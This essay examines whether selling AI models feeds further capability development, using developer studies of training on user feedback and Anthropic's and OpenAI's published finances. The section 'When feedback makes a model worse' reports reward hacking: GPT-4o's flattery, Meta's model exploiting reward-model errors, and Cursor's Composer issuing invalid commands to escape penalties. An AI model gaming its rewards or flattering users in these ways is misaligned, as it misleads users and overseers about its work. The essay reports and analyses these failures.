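# Does Commercial Deployment of AI Models Feed Further Capability Development?

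## What does it mean to say that selling AI models feeds the next ones?

Commercial deployment of an AI model means running it for outside customers, whether they pay or use it free. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both do this while training stronger models. People inside and outside the industry often hold that customers' use of today's models helps produce the next generation, an idea sometimes called a "feedback loop" or "flywheel". How far this is true matters for policy. A government could hardly slow development driven by sales without affecting products that people already rely on, but if sales do not drive development, it could regulate training and leave those products alone.

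### Training and serving

A large language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, many billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. In pre-training, the first large training run, the developer runs the program on a huge body of general text. An algorithm repeatedly compares the program's predictions with the text that actually follows and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently but is a poor assistant.

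Post-training shapes and extends what the model can do. The developer may train it on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. The scorer can be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

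Serving, which engineers also call inference, means running a trained model to answer a customer's question. Chips in a data centre hold copies of the finished weights and use them to compute the answer. This doesn't change the weights, no matter how many questions the model answers.

When a chatbot greets a returning customer with details from last month's conversation, the service has only stored some text and added it to the new request, though this can look like learning. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "fine-tuning" for any effort that makes a model perform better in an application. The efforts it lists include supervised fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters (its weights), as well as careful prompt wording and retrieval of outside documents, which improve the answers without changing the weights.

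So customers cannot improve a model just by using it. Someone must also record the conversations and train on them, spend the proceeds on the next training run, or, at a rival company, respond to the release. Each step is a decision, and people can decide against it or be required to.

### Usage data, revenue and competitive pressure

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names training data, computation and better algorithms as the three main ingredients of progress. Sales can supply training data directly, and the revenue can pay for computation and better algorithms.

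The data channel starts with the data customers leave behind, such as conversations, edits, ratings, and suggestions they accept or reject. *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* (Van Hautte, 2024), an opinion piece by a start-up founder, made the argument early. Van Hautte wrote that the leading developers had already consumed most of the suitable public text, so they would turn next to their own users' conversations. He argued that better models would draw more users, who would leave more data, and that one company might end up with something close to a monopoly, as Google did in search. He also conceded that no company had yet exploited this loop effectively, and that the improvements to OpenAI's GPT-4 up to then looked gradual.

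A "data flywheel" can also mean something narrower. Xu and colleagues model a company that builds a product on another firm's model, and assume that in the second period its cost of adapting that model is

C = cQ² / ((1 + kα)(1 + η)).

Here Q is the quality the company aims for, c a constant, α the amount of use its product had in the first period, k the strength of the flywheel and η the openness of the underlying model. When k = 0, past use makes no difference, and when kα = 1, it halves the cost. Xu and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, where each suggestion that a programmer accepts or rejects is a signal for later fine-tuning. But the experience accumulates with the firm that built the product and ties that firm to its model supplier. Xu and colleagues state that they do not mean a base model that improves as user data comes in. A flywheel of this kind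 could bring the supplier more revenue without improving its next model's training data. Their result is also theoretical, and they assume k rather than measure it.

Selling AI models can fund the next ones through the serving margin, the money left after paying to run models for customers. A developer can spend it on chips, researchers and training runs, or on something else. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Money matters because it buys computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that, at a high level, increasing computing power drives progress in machine intelligence. Growing sales also help indirectly by making it easier for a company to raise money from investors.

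Releasing a model can put competitive pressure on rivals even if the developer collects no data from it and loses money on every request. The release shows rivals what is possible and may take customers from them, and they may respond by training sooner, spending more or testing less. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 strategy statement from OpenAI, lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

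Developers also use their own models to do research, and this loop is easy to confuse with the ones that run through customers. In 2023, Anthropic said that coding models made its researchers more productive. The commentator thezvi, reading the prospectus for the company's share offering in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, to be the core of its business plan. Sales may pay for the chips this loop runs on, but the models could in principle do the same research if nobody outside the company had access to them.

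### Contributing, speeding up and being necessary

The claim that deployment "feeds" development can mean at least three things: that something from deployment goes into later models, that deployment makes later models arrive sooner, or that later models could not arrive without it. People often draw conclusions that require the last and strongest of these claims from evidence for the first and weakest.

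We can distinguish between contributing to development, speeding it up and being necessary for it by asking whether development would stop, slow or continue as before if one channel alone were closed. Suppose a developer trains on its customers' conversations and then a law forbids it. If the developer can hire people to write equally good conversations at the same cost and speed, the next model arrives on schedule. The customers' data contributed, since the developer trained on it, but it didn't speed up development. If the replacement costs more or takes longer, progress slows, which means the data had been speeding it up. The data was necessary only if there is no replacement at any price.

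How much AI development depends on sales varies by company. A company with no other business might have to stop training if it lost its sales revenue, while a rival with a profitable search engine could continue. The effect also depends on how long sales stop. Investors will fund years of development without sales if they expect sales later, but if a government banned sales permanently, much of that investment would probably disappear too. A short interruption can therefore make revenue look less important than it is.

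Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. So a company can build a strong model before it has customers for it, but we can't tell from this one example whether anyone would have financed Anthropic with no prospect of customers.

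### The loop as a formula

For the revenue channel the difference between helping and sustaining has a simple mathematical form. Let E be the money that comes from outside, from investors or a parent company, and suppose that each dollar spent on development later returns r dollars that the company puts back into development. The first round of spending is E. It returns rE, which pays for a second round, which returns r²E, and so on. For r below 1 the total is

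E + rE + r²E + r³E + … = E/(1 − r).

If E = 100 and r = 0.5, the rounds are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which add up to 200. Sales have doubled the spending that investors alone would have funded. Without the revenue channel, r = 0 and the total falls to 100, so development shrinks but does not stop. If r is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before and the sum has no limit. The loop then needs some E to start, but no further money from outside.

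The value of r depends on revenue, the cost of serving customers, and the share of the remainder that the company reinvests. Suppose a dollar of development brings in $2.00 of revenue, serving the customers costs $1.20, and the company reinvests three quarters of the remaining 80 cents. Then r is 0.6 and the total is 250. Lower serving costs raise r, and paying dividends lowers it. The same small change matters much more when r is already high. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 200 to 250, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 500 to 1,000. A policy that slightly reduces the margin could therefore have a modest effect on a company funded mainly by investors and a large one on a company funded mainly by its customers.

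This model leaves a good deal out. It adds up dollars, and doubling the dollars need not double capability. Each round takes time, perhaps a year or more, and r will not stay constant as markets fill up and prices fall. E and r are also linked, because investors put money in when they expect r to be high. The other two channels have no separate terms. Usage data would show up as more capability for each dollar, and competitive pressure as a larger reinvested share or as new outside money at a rival. The formula does show that "sales pay for part of development" and "development pays for itself" are different claims, with a threshold at r = 1 between them.

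### What developers and their critics say about deployment

In 2023, OpenAI argued for deployment mainly as a way to make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) gradual, and its case had little to do with money. It defines AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people and institutions get time to understand these systems, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. It also argued that because expert predictions had mostly been wrong, developers should release weaker systems and learn from what happens. In a copy of the statement on the Alignment Forum, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also said that many at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then advance slowly. One reason was that this would leave less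 "compute overhang", which is unused computing capacity that builds up and could later allow a sudden jump. On that view, some acceleration now is acceptable or even welcome.

OpenAI has kept the core of this argument. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that learns from "iterative deployment", a series of releases with lessons drawn from each. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that this suits the company's commercial strategy, which is true but does not make the argument wrong. A larger problem with the argument is that learning from released models gives no reason to train the next one quickly. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and in *AI progress and recommendations* it asked whether the whole field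 should slow down as systems approach the ability to improve themselves.

Anthropic's reasoning depends more directly on the frontier, the highest level of capability that anyone has reached. In 2023 it argued that safety research needs frontier models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models are dangerous, only work with them is likely to produce the evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, from January 2026, says that commercial success "allows us to do research on frontier models" and is central to the company's mission. This is a developer's own statement that revenue supports its frontier research, and it does not establish that the field as a whole depends on revenue. Anthropic also makes its argument conditional, saying that *if* powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better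 to have developers focused on safety at the frontier.

Critics challenge that condition. If each strong release pushes rivals to move faster, then a careful company that sells frontier models helps create the situation it offers as its excuse. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, charges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then released Claude 3 Opus and successors that advanced the frontier. People at the company reject this kind of criticism. One of them, replying to *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a hostile essay on LessWrong, disputed many of its factual claims and its view on whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The mechanism itself is less controversial than this exchange suggests,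 since Anthropic warned of competitive races in 2023 and promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. The dispute is largely over how strong the effect is and whether being at the frontier is worth it.

Advocates of a training freeze would let companies keep serving their existing models but stop them from training more capable ones. This is possible only because serving a model doesn't change its weights. Advocates don't need to take a view on r, because nobody could spend the revenue earned during a freeze on a stronger model until the freeze ended. Individual companies have already held back training while they kept selling. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude kept growing. But thezvi concludes from the same prospectus that Anthropic will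 not attempt a general slowdown alone.

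## Do users' conversations make later models better?

Companies that train on their users' conversations get models that people use more and complain about less. There is much less evidence that these models also become better at hard problems in mathematics, science or programming. In those fields, developers have sources of training data that don't depend on having customers.

### From a logged conversation to a new model

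Meta has published an unusually detailed account of improving a model with users' conversations. The company lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create AI characters and chat with them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took the model behind these characters through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1, its general-purpose model.

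The service produces far more conversations than Meta could use, so the company selects a sample. It first discards conversations that fail privacy and safety checks. A small model then turns each remaining conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the pipeline drops conversations whose numbers nearly match. Further rules keep the sample balanced. For example, at least 10% must be opening exchanges, and no character may supply more than 3%.

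Trained annotators then read the selected conversations. They compare two possible replies to the same message and choose the more engaging one, which gives a preference pair. They also rewrite poor replies. To score replies that nobody has compared, Meta trains a separate reward model, which gives each reply a number r. The difference between two scores yields the predicted chance that an annotator would prefer reply A to reply B:

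P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two replies have equal reward scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one an annotator prefers. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the replies that annotators chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. Meta also trains smaller models to predict what users will do, such as send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

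Meta then begins updating the chat model. For each selected message, it generates several replies, keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold, and trains the chat model to imitate the replies it kept. Next, Meta briefly trains the model directly on preference pairs to make urgent fixes to safety and style. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, in which the reward model scores the chat model's new replies to users' messages.

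Meta uses offline tests to pick the best candidate, then runs an A/B test on live users. A random group, typically 10% of traffic, gets the new version while a group of the same size keeps the current one. Meta then compares the two groups' behaviour over a week. After release, Meta uses conversations with the new version as the data for the next one.

### What Meta's loop improved

Seven of the 15 versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Of those eight, seven raised both of Meta's measures of engagement. "Breadth" is the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and "depth" is the average amount of activity among active users. The fourteenth version raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2% over the previous version, and the largest gain in depth for any version was 19.4%.

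These figures measure how much people used the characters, and a model can raise them without becoming more capable. On standard tests, the seventh version did worse than the Llama model it started from, scoring 50.5 against 68.0 on hard mathematics problems, 66.6 against 86.0 on a programming test, and 39.3 against 46.7 on graduate-level science questions. Live data cannot have caused these losses, since the seventh version was the last before launch. Over the same months, however, annotators came to like the model's conversation more, preferring the third version to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons and the seventh in 46.2%.

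The model did get better at following instructions. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. Most of this improvement also came before launch, when Meta was working with internal testers and annotators, so it did not depend on millions of users.

In one experiment, Nie and colleagues isolated an effect of live data by training two copies of a model with RL, one on messages from users of the latest version and the other on messages from users of earlier versions. The newer messages gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Because both sets came from users, the experiment measures the value of recent user data over older user data. It doesn't show how a model trained without user data would have done. Some of the other gains had little to do with conversations. For example, letting characters generate pictures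 on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI, uses its customers' reactions more directly. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and explain how the company turns the responses into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

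0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for making a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. The method works only with responses to the model's current behaviour, so Cursor releases each partly trained version to users and collects their reactions. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours.

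The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers got roughly as much useful code as before, with fewer interruptions. That improves the product, but it isn't clear that the model got better at programming.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result before release. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and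 response time fell by 10.3%. Lasting edits are better evidence of useful work than longer chats. However, the gains are small, and the figures come from Cursor itself.

### How much the feedback itself adds

Comparing a new model with an old one doesn't show how much of the gain came from users' feedback and how much from additional training of any kind. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the two, though it used stored conversations rather than a live product. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% contained praise.

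Jin and colleagues turned these conversations into preference pairs in two ways. In user-guided rewriting, a model revises its unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, and the revision and the original form a pair. With user-based rewards, a model summarises a user's past conversations in a short profile, then writes 64 replies to a request. A reward model uses the profile to score the replies, and the best and worst form a pair. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on rewrites made without the user's feedback and on scores given without the profile. All versions started from a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

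| Training method | Fit with user's profile | Overall user preference | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.2 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 52.5 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without profile | 52.7 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The first two columns of scores show how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to ChatGPT's original, and the last two come from standard tests of how well a model follows instructions. Feedback and profiles clearly improved scores for whether a particular user would like the reply. They added about a point at most on the standard tests, except on AlpacaEval without its correction for longer answers, where profiles scored 83.4 against 73.3. All four methods used real users' requests, so the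 comparison measures the value of users' reactions and histories but not of the requests themselves.

Jin and colleagues also raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. The users in that experiment were simulated by a program that pointed out wrong steps in solutions to mathematics problems, which human annotators had already marked. The result shows that pointing out mistakes can improve reasoning, but customers would have to find the mistakes first. Real feedback also needed heavy filtering. On the user-based evaluation, rewrites gained 23.4 points with a quality filter and 2.5 without one.

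*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of updating a customer support system at Airbnb, in which a model finds relevant documents and drafts replies for human staff. In the older process, annotators labelled stored cases in batches, and an update took three months. In the newer one, 40 staff members labelled the model's work while handling more than 5,000 live cases, and updates took weeks. The staff chose the better of two drafts, said whether they had used it, and marked documents as relevant or missing. The share of relevant documents among the system's top 75 results rose from 63.4% to 67.0% with batch labels and to 70.8% with live ones. Helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.691 with batch labels and to 0.713 with live ones.

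Batch labels therefore achieved about half of the first improvement and 60% of the second. The test cases came from the live process, which may have favoured the live labels. Labelling during live work mainly sped up improvement. The labels came from employees, although customers supplied the cases. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on a model with 70 billion weights, the effect on helpfulness was mixed, so the gains in smaller models may not carry over to stronger ones.

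### When feedback makes a model worse

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had earlier admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum.

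The ratings may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI had also changed the model's use of memory and added newer data. It is clearer why OpenAI's checks failed. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users in the A/B test liked it, so OpenAI released it. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to elicit.

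Meta had a similar failure with its twelfth version. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old one's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual, but on internal testers' conversations the rate was only 43.7%. With real users, depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that RL had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning. They also keep predictions of users' behaviour out of the RL reward and use them only to help choose which replies the model should imitate. People often give a thumbs-up while saying thanks or goodbye at the end of a chat, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups learns to flatter. The main reward comes from the annotators.

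Cursor also found that Composer had learned to exploit gaps in its scoring during RL. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer could avoid a penalty by issuing one on a task it was likely to fail. Training reinforced this habit until Cursor counted such attempts as failures. Composer also began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use reveals such exploits better than simulation does, because people with work to finish notice them. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but live use would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, which many users liked.

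*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when a model learns from feedback every night for weeks. The models were very small, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, and the users were simulated. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In a simulated web shop, training with a judge that had access to the true outcomes raised the model's score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

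Judges that saw only the users' reactions did less well. One of them counted polite thanks after a failed purchase as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the model trained on one to three such cases on the first night. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best score for two weeks, but by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the examples they trained on were correct. Kongsilp does not establish the cause.

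The second setting was a customer-service test in which customers could not see the database that recorded whether their requests had gone through. They often thanked the model for work it had not done, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. After training, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered it, to 13%, so bad feedback was not the whole cause.

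A company with millions of conversations would not let three of them dominate a training run, so the sudden collapses may happen only in tiny models trained on few examples. More conversations don't help when outcomes are hidden, because none of the customers can see the database. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer programming tasks to be rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a finished result. It will be clearer only if the user can tell whether the result is right, which gets harder as models take on work their users could not do themselves.

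### Training without customers

People's sessions at their computers look like obvious training data for a model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built such a model with a loop that runs on the model's own attempts. As ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) explains, the model works through tasks on thousands of virtual machines, and a check V marks each attempt 1 for good or 0 for poor. Good attempts join the examples of high-quality work on which ByteDance trains the next version:

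examples for version t + 1 = examples for version t + new attempts with V = 1.

Poor attempts go into an earlier, broader stage of training. The next version succeeds more often and so produces more good examples.

To start the loop, ByteDance used tutorials and demonstrations from the internet, synthetic examples and recordings by recruited annotators. The annotators installed recording software on their own computers and spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices worked out unfamiliar ones by trial and error. This gave the company recordings of realistic computer use without taking them from customers. UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5 on OSWorld, which tests tasks on desktop computers, and 73.3 on AndroidWorld, a similar test for phones. It beat its predecessor and, on several tests, the OpenAI and Anthropic systems of the time. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical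 Report* therefore shows that a loop of this kind can add capability without customers, though customers' sessions might have added more. UI-TARS-2 also started from Seed1.6, a general ByteDance model with its own training data.

Automatic checks are the most scalable substitute for users' feedback. A program can test whether code works, whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether a file has ended up in the right folder, so a model can make as many attempts as the developer can pay to compute. Even Jackson and colleagues, who train on live use, call simulated coding environments the primary way to train models like Composer and say this has worked very well. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes Cursor's method as further training and RL on an openly available model, followed by specialisation around real use, so the live data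 refined a model that could already program.

Jackson and colleagues use live data because a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. Synthetic data, which models write, has the same problem when it stands in for people. Kongsilp asked a model with 32 billion weights to write several kinds of user reactions and then classify them. It misclassified about half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval. Synthetic attempts at a programming task don't have this problem if a program can test them.

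Paid annotators and experts can judge what a program can't, and Meta relied mainly on their judgments even with millions of users. But their labels become outdated. A Meta reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on that month's conversations. On the next three batches, its accuracy was between 56% and 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Annotators can write their own conversations, but they need recent examples of how people use a product to keep up with its changes.

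None of these studies measures how much usage data, checked tasks, synthetic data and paid experts each contributed to a frontier model's recent gains. But their results suggest that if developers lost access to usage data alone, chat products would probably fit their users less well and adapt more slowly. Progress in programming and mathematics would probably continue at nearly the same pace, because developers can check those tasks without customers. The effect on work that is hard to check automatically and depends on what people want, such as advice or writing, would fall in between, and developers would have to rely more on paid experts for it.

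### Learning from use without training on it

A company can learn from its customers' conversations even if it never trains on them, for instance because its contracts forbid it. The company can see which tasks the model fails at, then build similar tasks with checked answers or hire experts to help fix the weakness. OpenAI monitored early use of its GPT-4o update and recognised within two days of full release that the model was too flattering. It then began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also realised that asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become much more common than a year earlier, and gave such conversations more weight in its safety work.

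Employees can sometimes supply this knowledge. Cursor built its test set for Composer from requests by its own engineers and researchers, along with carefully prepared solutions. That works well for a coding tool because its makers resemble its customers. Meta, however, needed a wider group of users to discover that its characters were answering Hindi speakers in English. It then used new training examples and annotators' preferences to reduce the rate of this error from 75% to 1.5% in its tests.

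## How much of a new model do customers pay for?

In 2025 investors covered more than 60% of what Anthropic and OpenAI spent. By 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying enough to cover all the computing its researchers used, and almost enough to cover all the company's costs. Neither company publishes the cost of a single model, so we can only approximate the share customers pay for by comparing research spending with the money left over from sales.

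Anthropic offers the clearest view because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, included results up to June, and an amendment a week later added July to September. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited.

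### Two half-years at Anthropic

The accounts group costs by purpose. "Cost of revenue" is what Anthropic pays to run Claude for paying customers. "Research and development" is mostly compute (computing capacity) for training and experiments, plus Claude's use inside the company. "Sales and marketing" includes the cut that cloud companies take when they resell Claude. All three include some compute, and Anthropic publishes the total but not the split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the research part. Its estimate is effectively total compute minus the cost of serving customers and the most that free access could have cost.

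| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filing |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Journalist's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Journalist's estimate |
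| Revenue left after serving | 12% | 85% | Journalist's calculation |
| Revenue left after serving, partner fees and marketing | 2% | 66% | Journalist's calculation |

In the first half of 2025, the 2% left over from Anthropic's sales came to about $23 million, while research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion of compute. Sales therefore covered about 2 cents of every dollar of that compute. Investors paid for the rest, as well as the researchers' salaries.

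A year later, Anthropic had 66% of a much larger revenue left, or about $10.8 billion. It spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for research and internal use, so it had about $1.80 left from sales for every dollar of that spending. Even if the estimated split is wrong, the $10.8 billion was enough to cover this compute, because it exceeded the company's entire compute bill.

The remaining $4.8 billion or so had to cover salaries and other costs. The Indian Express reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so these other costs came to about $5.5 billion. Customers therefore paid for all of the research compute and most of these other costs. The entire loss came in the first quarter. Understanding AI (2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second.

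Part of the improvement came from timing. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged, revenue rose much faster than the compute bill. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It would have fallen at a company that had ordered too much capacity.

Most of the money comes from businesses. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), customers who spend at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. People who use Claude free cost the company up to $640 million in the same period. They help pay for research only if they later subscribe or persuade an employer to subscribe.

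### Later results and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss, of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

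Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, points to slowing sales growth. Revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Compute spending grew faster, reaching $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell from $2.08 to about $1.72.

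OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives the main figures from those accounts. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the same year.

| | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
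| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $34.50 billion | 96% |

In 2025 OpenAI sold almost three times as much as Anthropic and also spent almost three times as much, so sales covered a similar share of each company's costs. These totals don't separate research from serving, so we can't repeat the half-year calculation for OpenAI. Close to half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

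Sales can keep paying for research only if they grow as fast as its cost. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that this spending rose 329% in the first nine months of 2026, to 4.3 times the year-earlier level. Revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period, so customers' share of the costs rose quickly. Few companies sustain growth like that for long. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling every year while its revenue only doubled, investors would soon be paying for most of its research again.

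### What became of the investors' money

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. thezvi concludes that the company "has spent very little money", which would mean that investors hardly mattered.

However, the $9.4 billion difference is only what Anthropic spent beyond what its customers paid. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, roughly $400 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, for a total of about $21 billion. If revenue roughly equals the cash that customers paid, Anthropic had spent about $31 billion by June 2026, and investors had supplied about 30% of it.

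The investors' share was much larger in the early years. thezvi estimates Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, so the company must have spent about $13 billion of investors' money by the end of 2025. Customers had paid about $5 billion by then. Investors had therefore supplied more than 70% of the money for the models that Anthropic was selling at the start of 2026, and customers would have had little to buy without those models.

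The balance was also large in large part because Anthropic had announced a $65 billion funding round on 28 May 2026, a month before the end of the half-year. That was almost half of everything it had ever raised, and the company had had little time to spend it. The money was useful even unspent, since a supplier is more likely to reserve chips years ahead for a customer holding $130 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives the balance at the end of September as $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, almost the same total as in June.

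### How sales attract investors

Revenue also pays for research indirectly. Investors value a company by the profits they expect from it, and they expect more profit when sales are growing fast. At a higher valuation, the company can raise more money by selling the same fraction of its shares.

Anthropic's share sale shows how large this effect can be. The company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds at about $91.6 billion before fees. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven companies that make chips or rent out computing capacity, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) lists compute and infrastructure among the planned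 uses of the money.

Together the two sales brought in $117.6 billion, about eleven times what Anthropic had left from customers in the first half of the year after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. We can express the link to revenue in a simple formula. If R is annual revenue, m is how many times annual revenue the company is worth, and s is the fraction of the company it sells, then

new capital = s × m × R.

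At the third quarter's pace, R was about $68 billion a year. A valuation of $1.5 trillion makes m about 22, and Anthropic sold about 8% of the company, so s was 0.08. Anthropic thus raised about $1.70 of new capital for each dollar of annual revenue. If m stayed at 22, a contract worth $1 billion a year would let the company raise another $1.7 billion by selling the same fraction of its shares.

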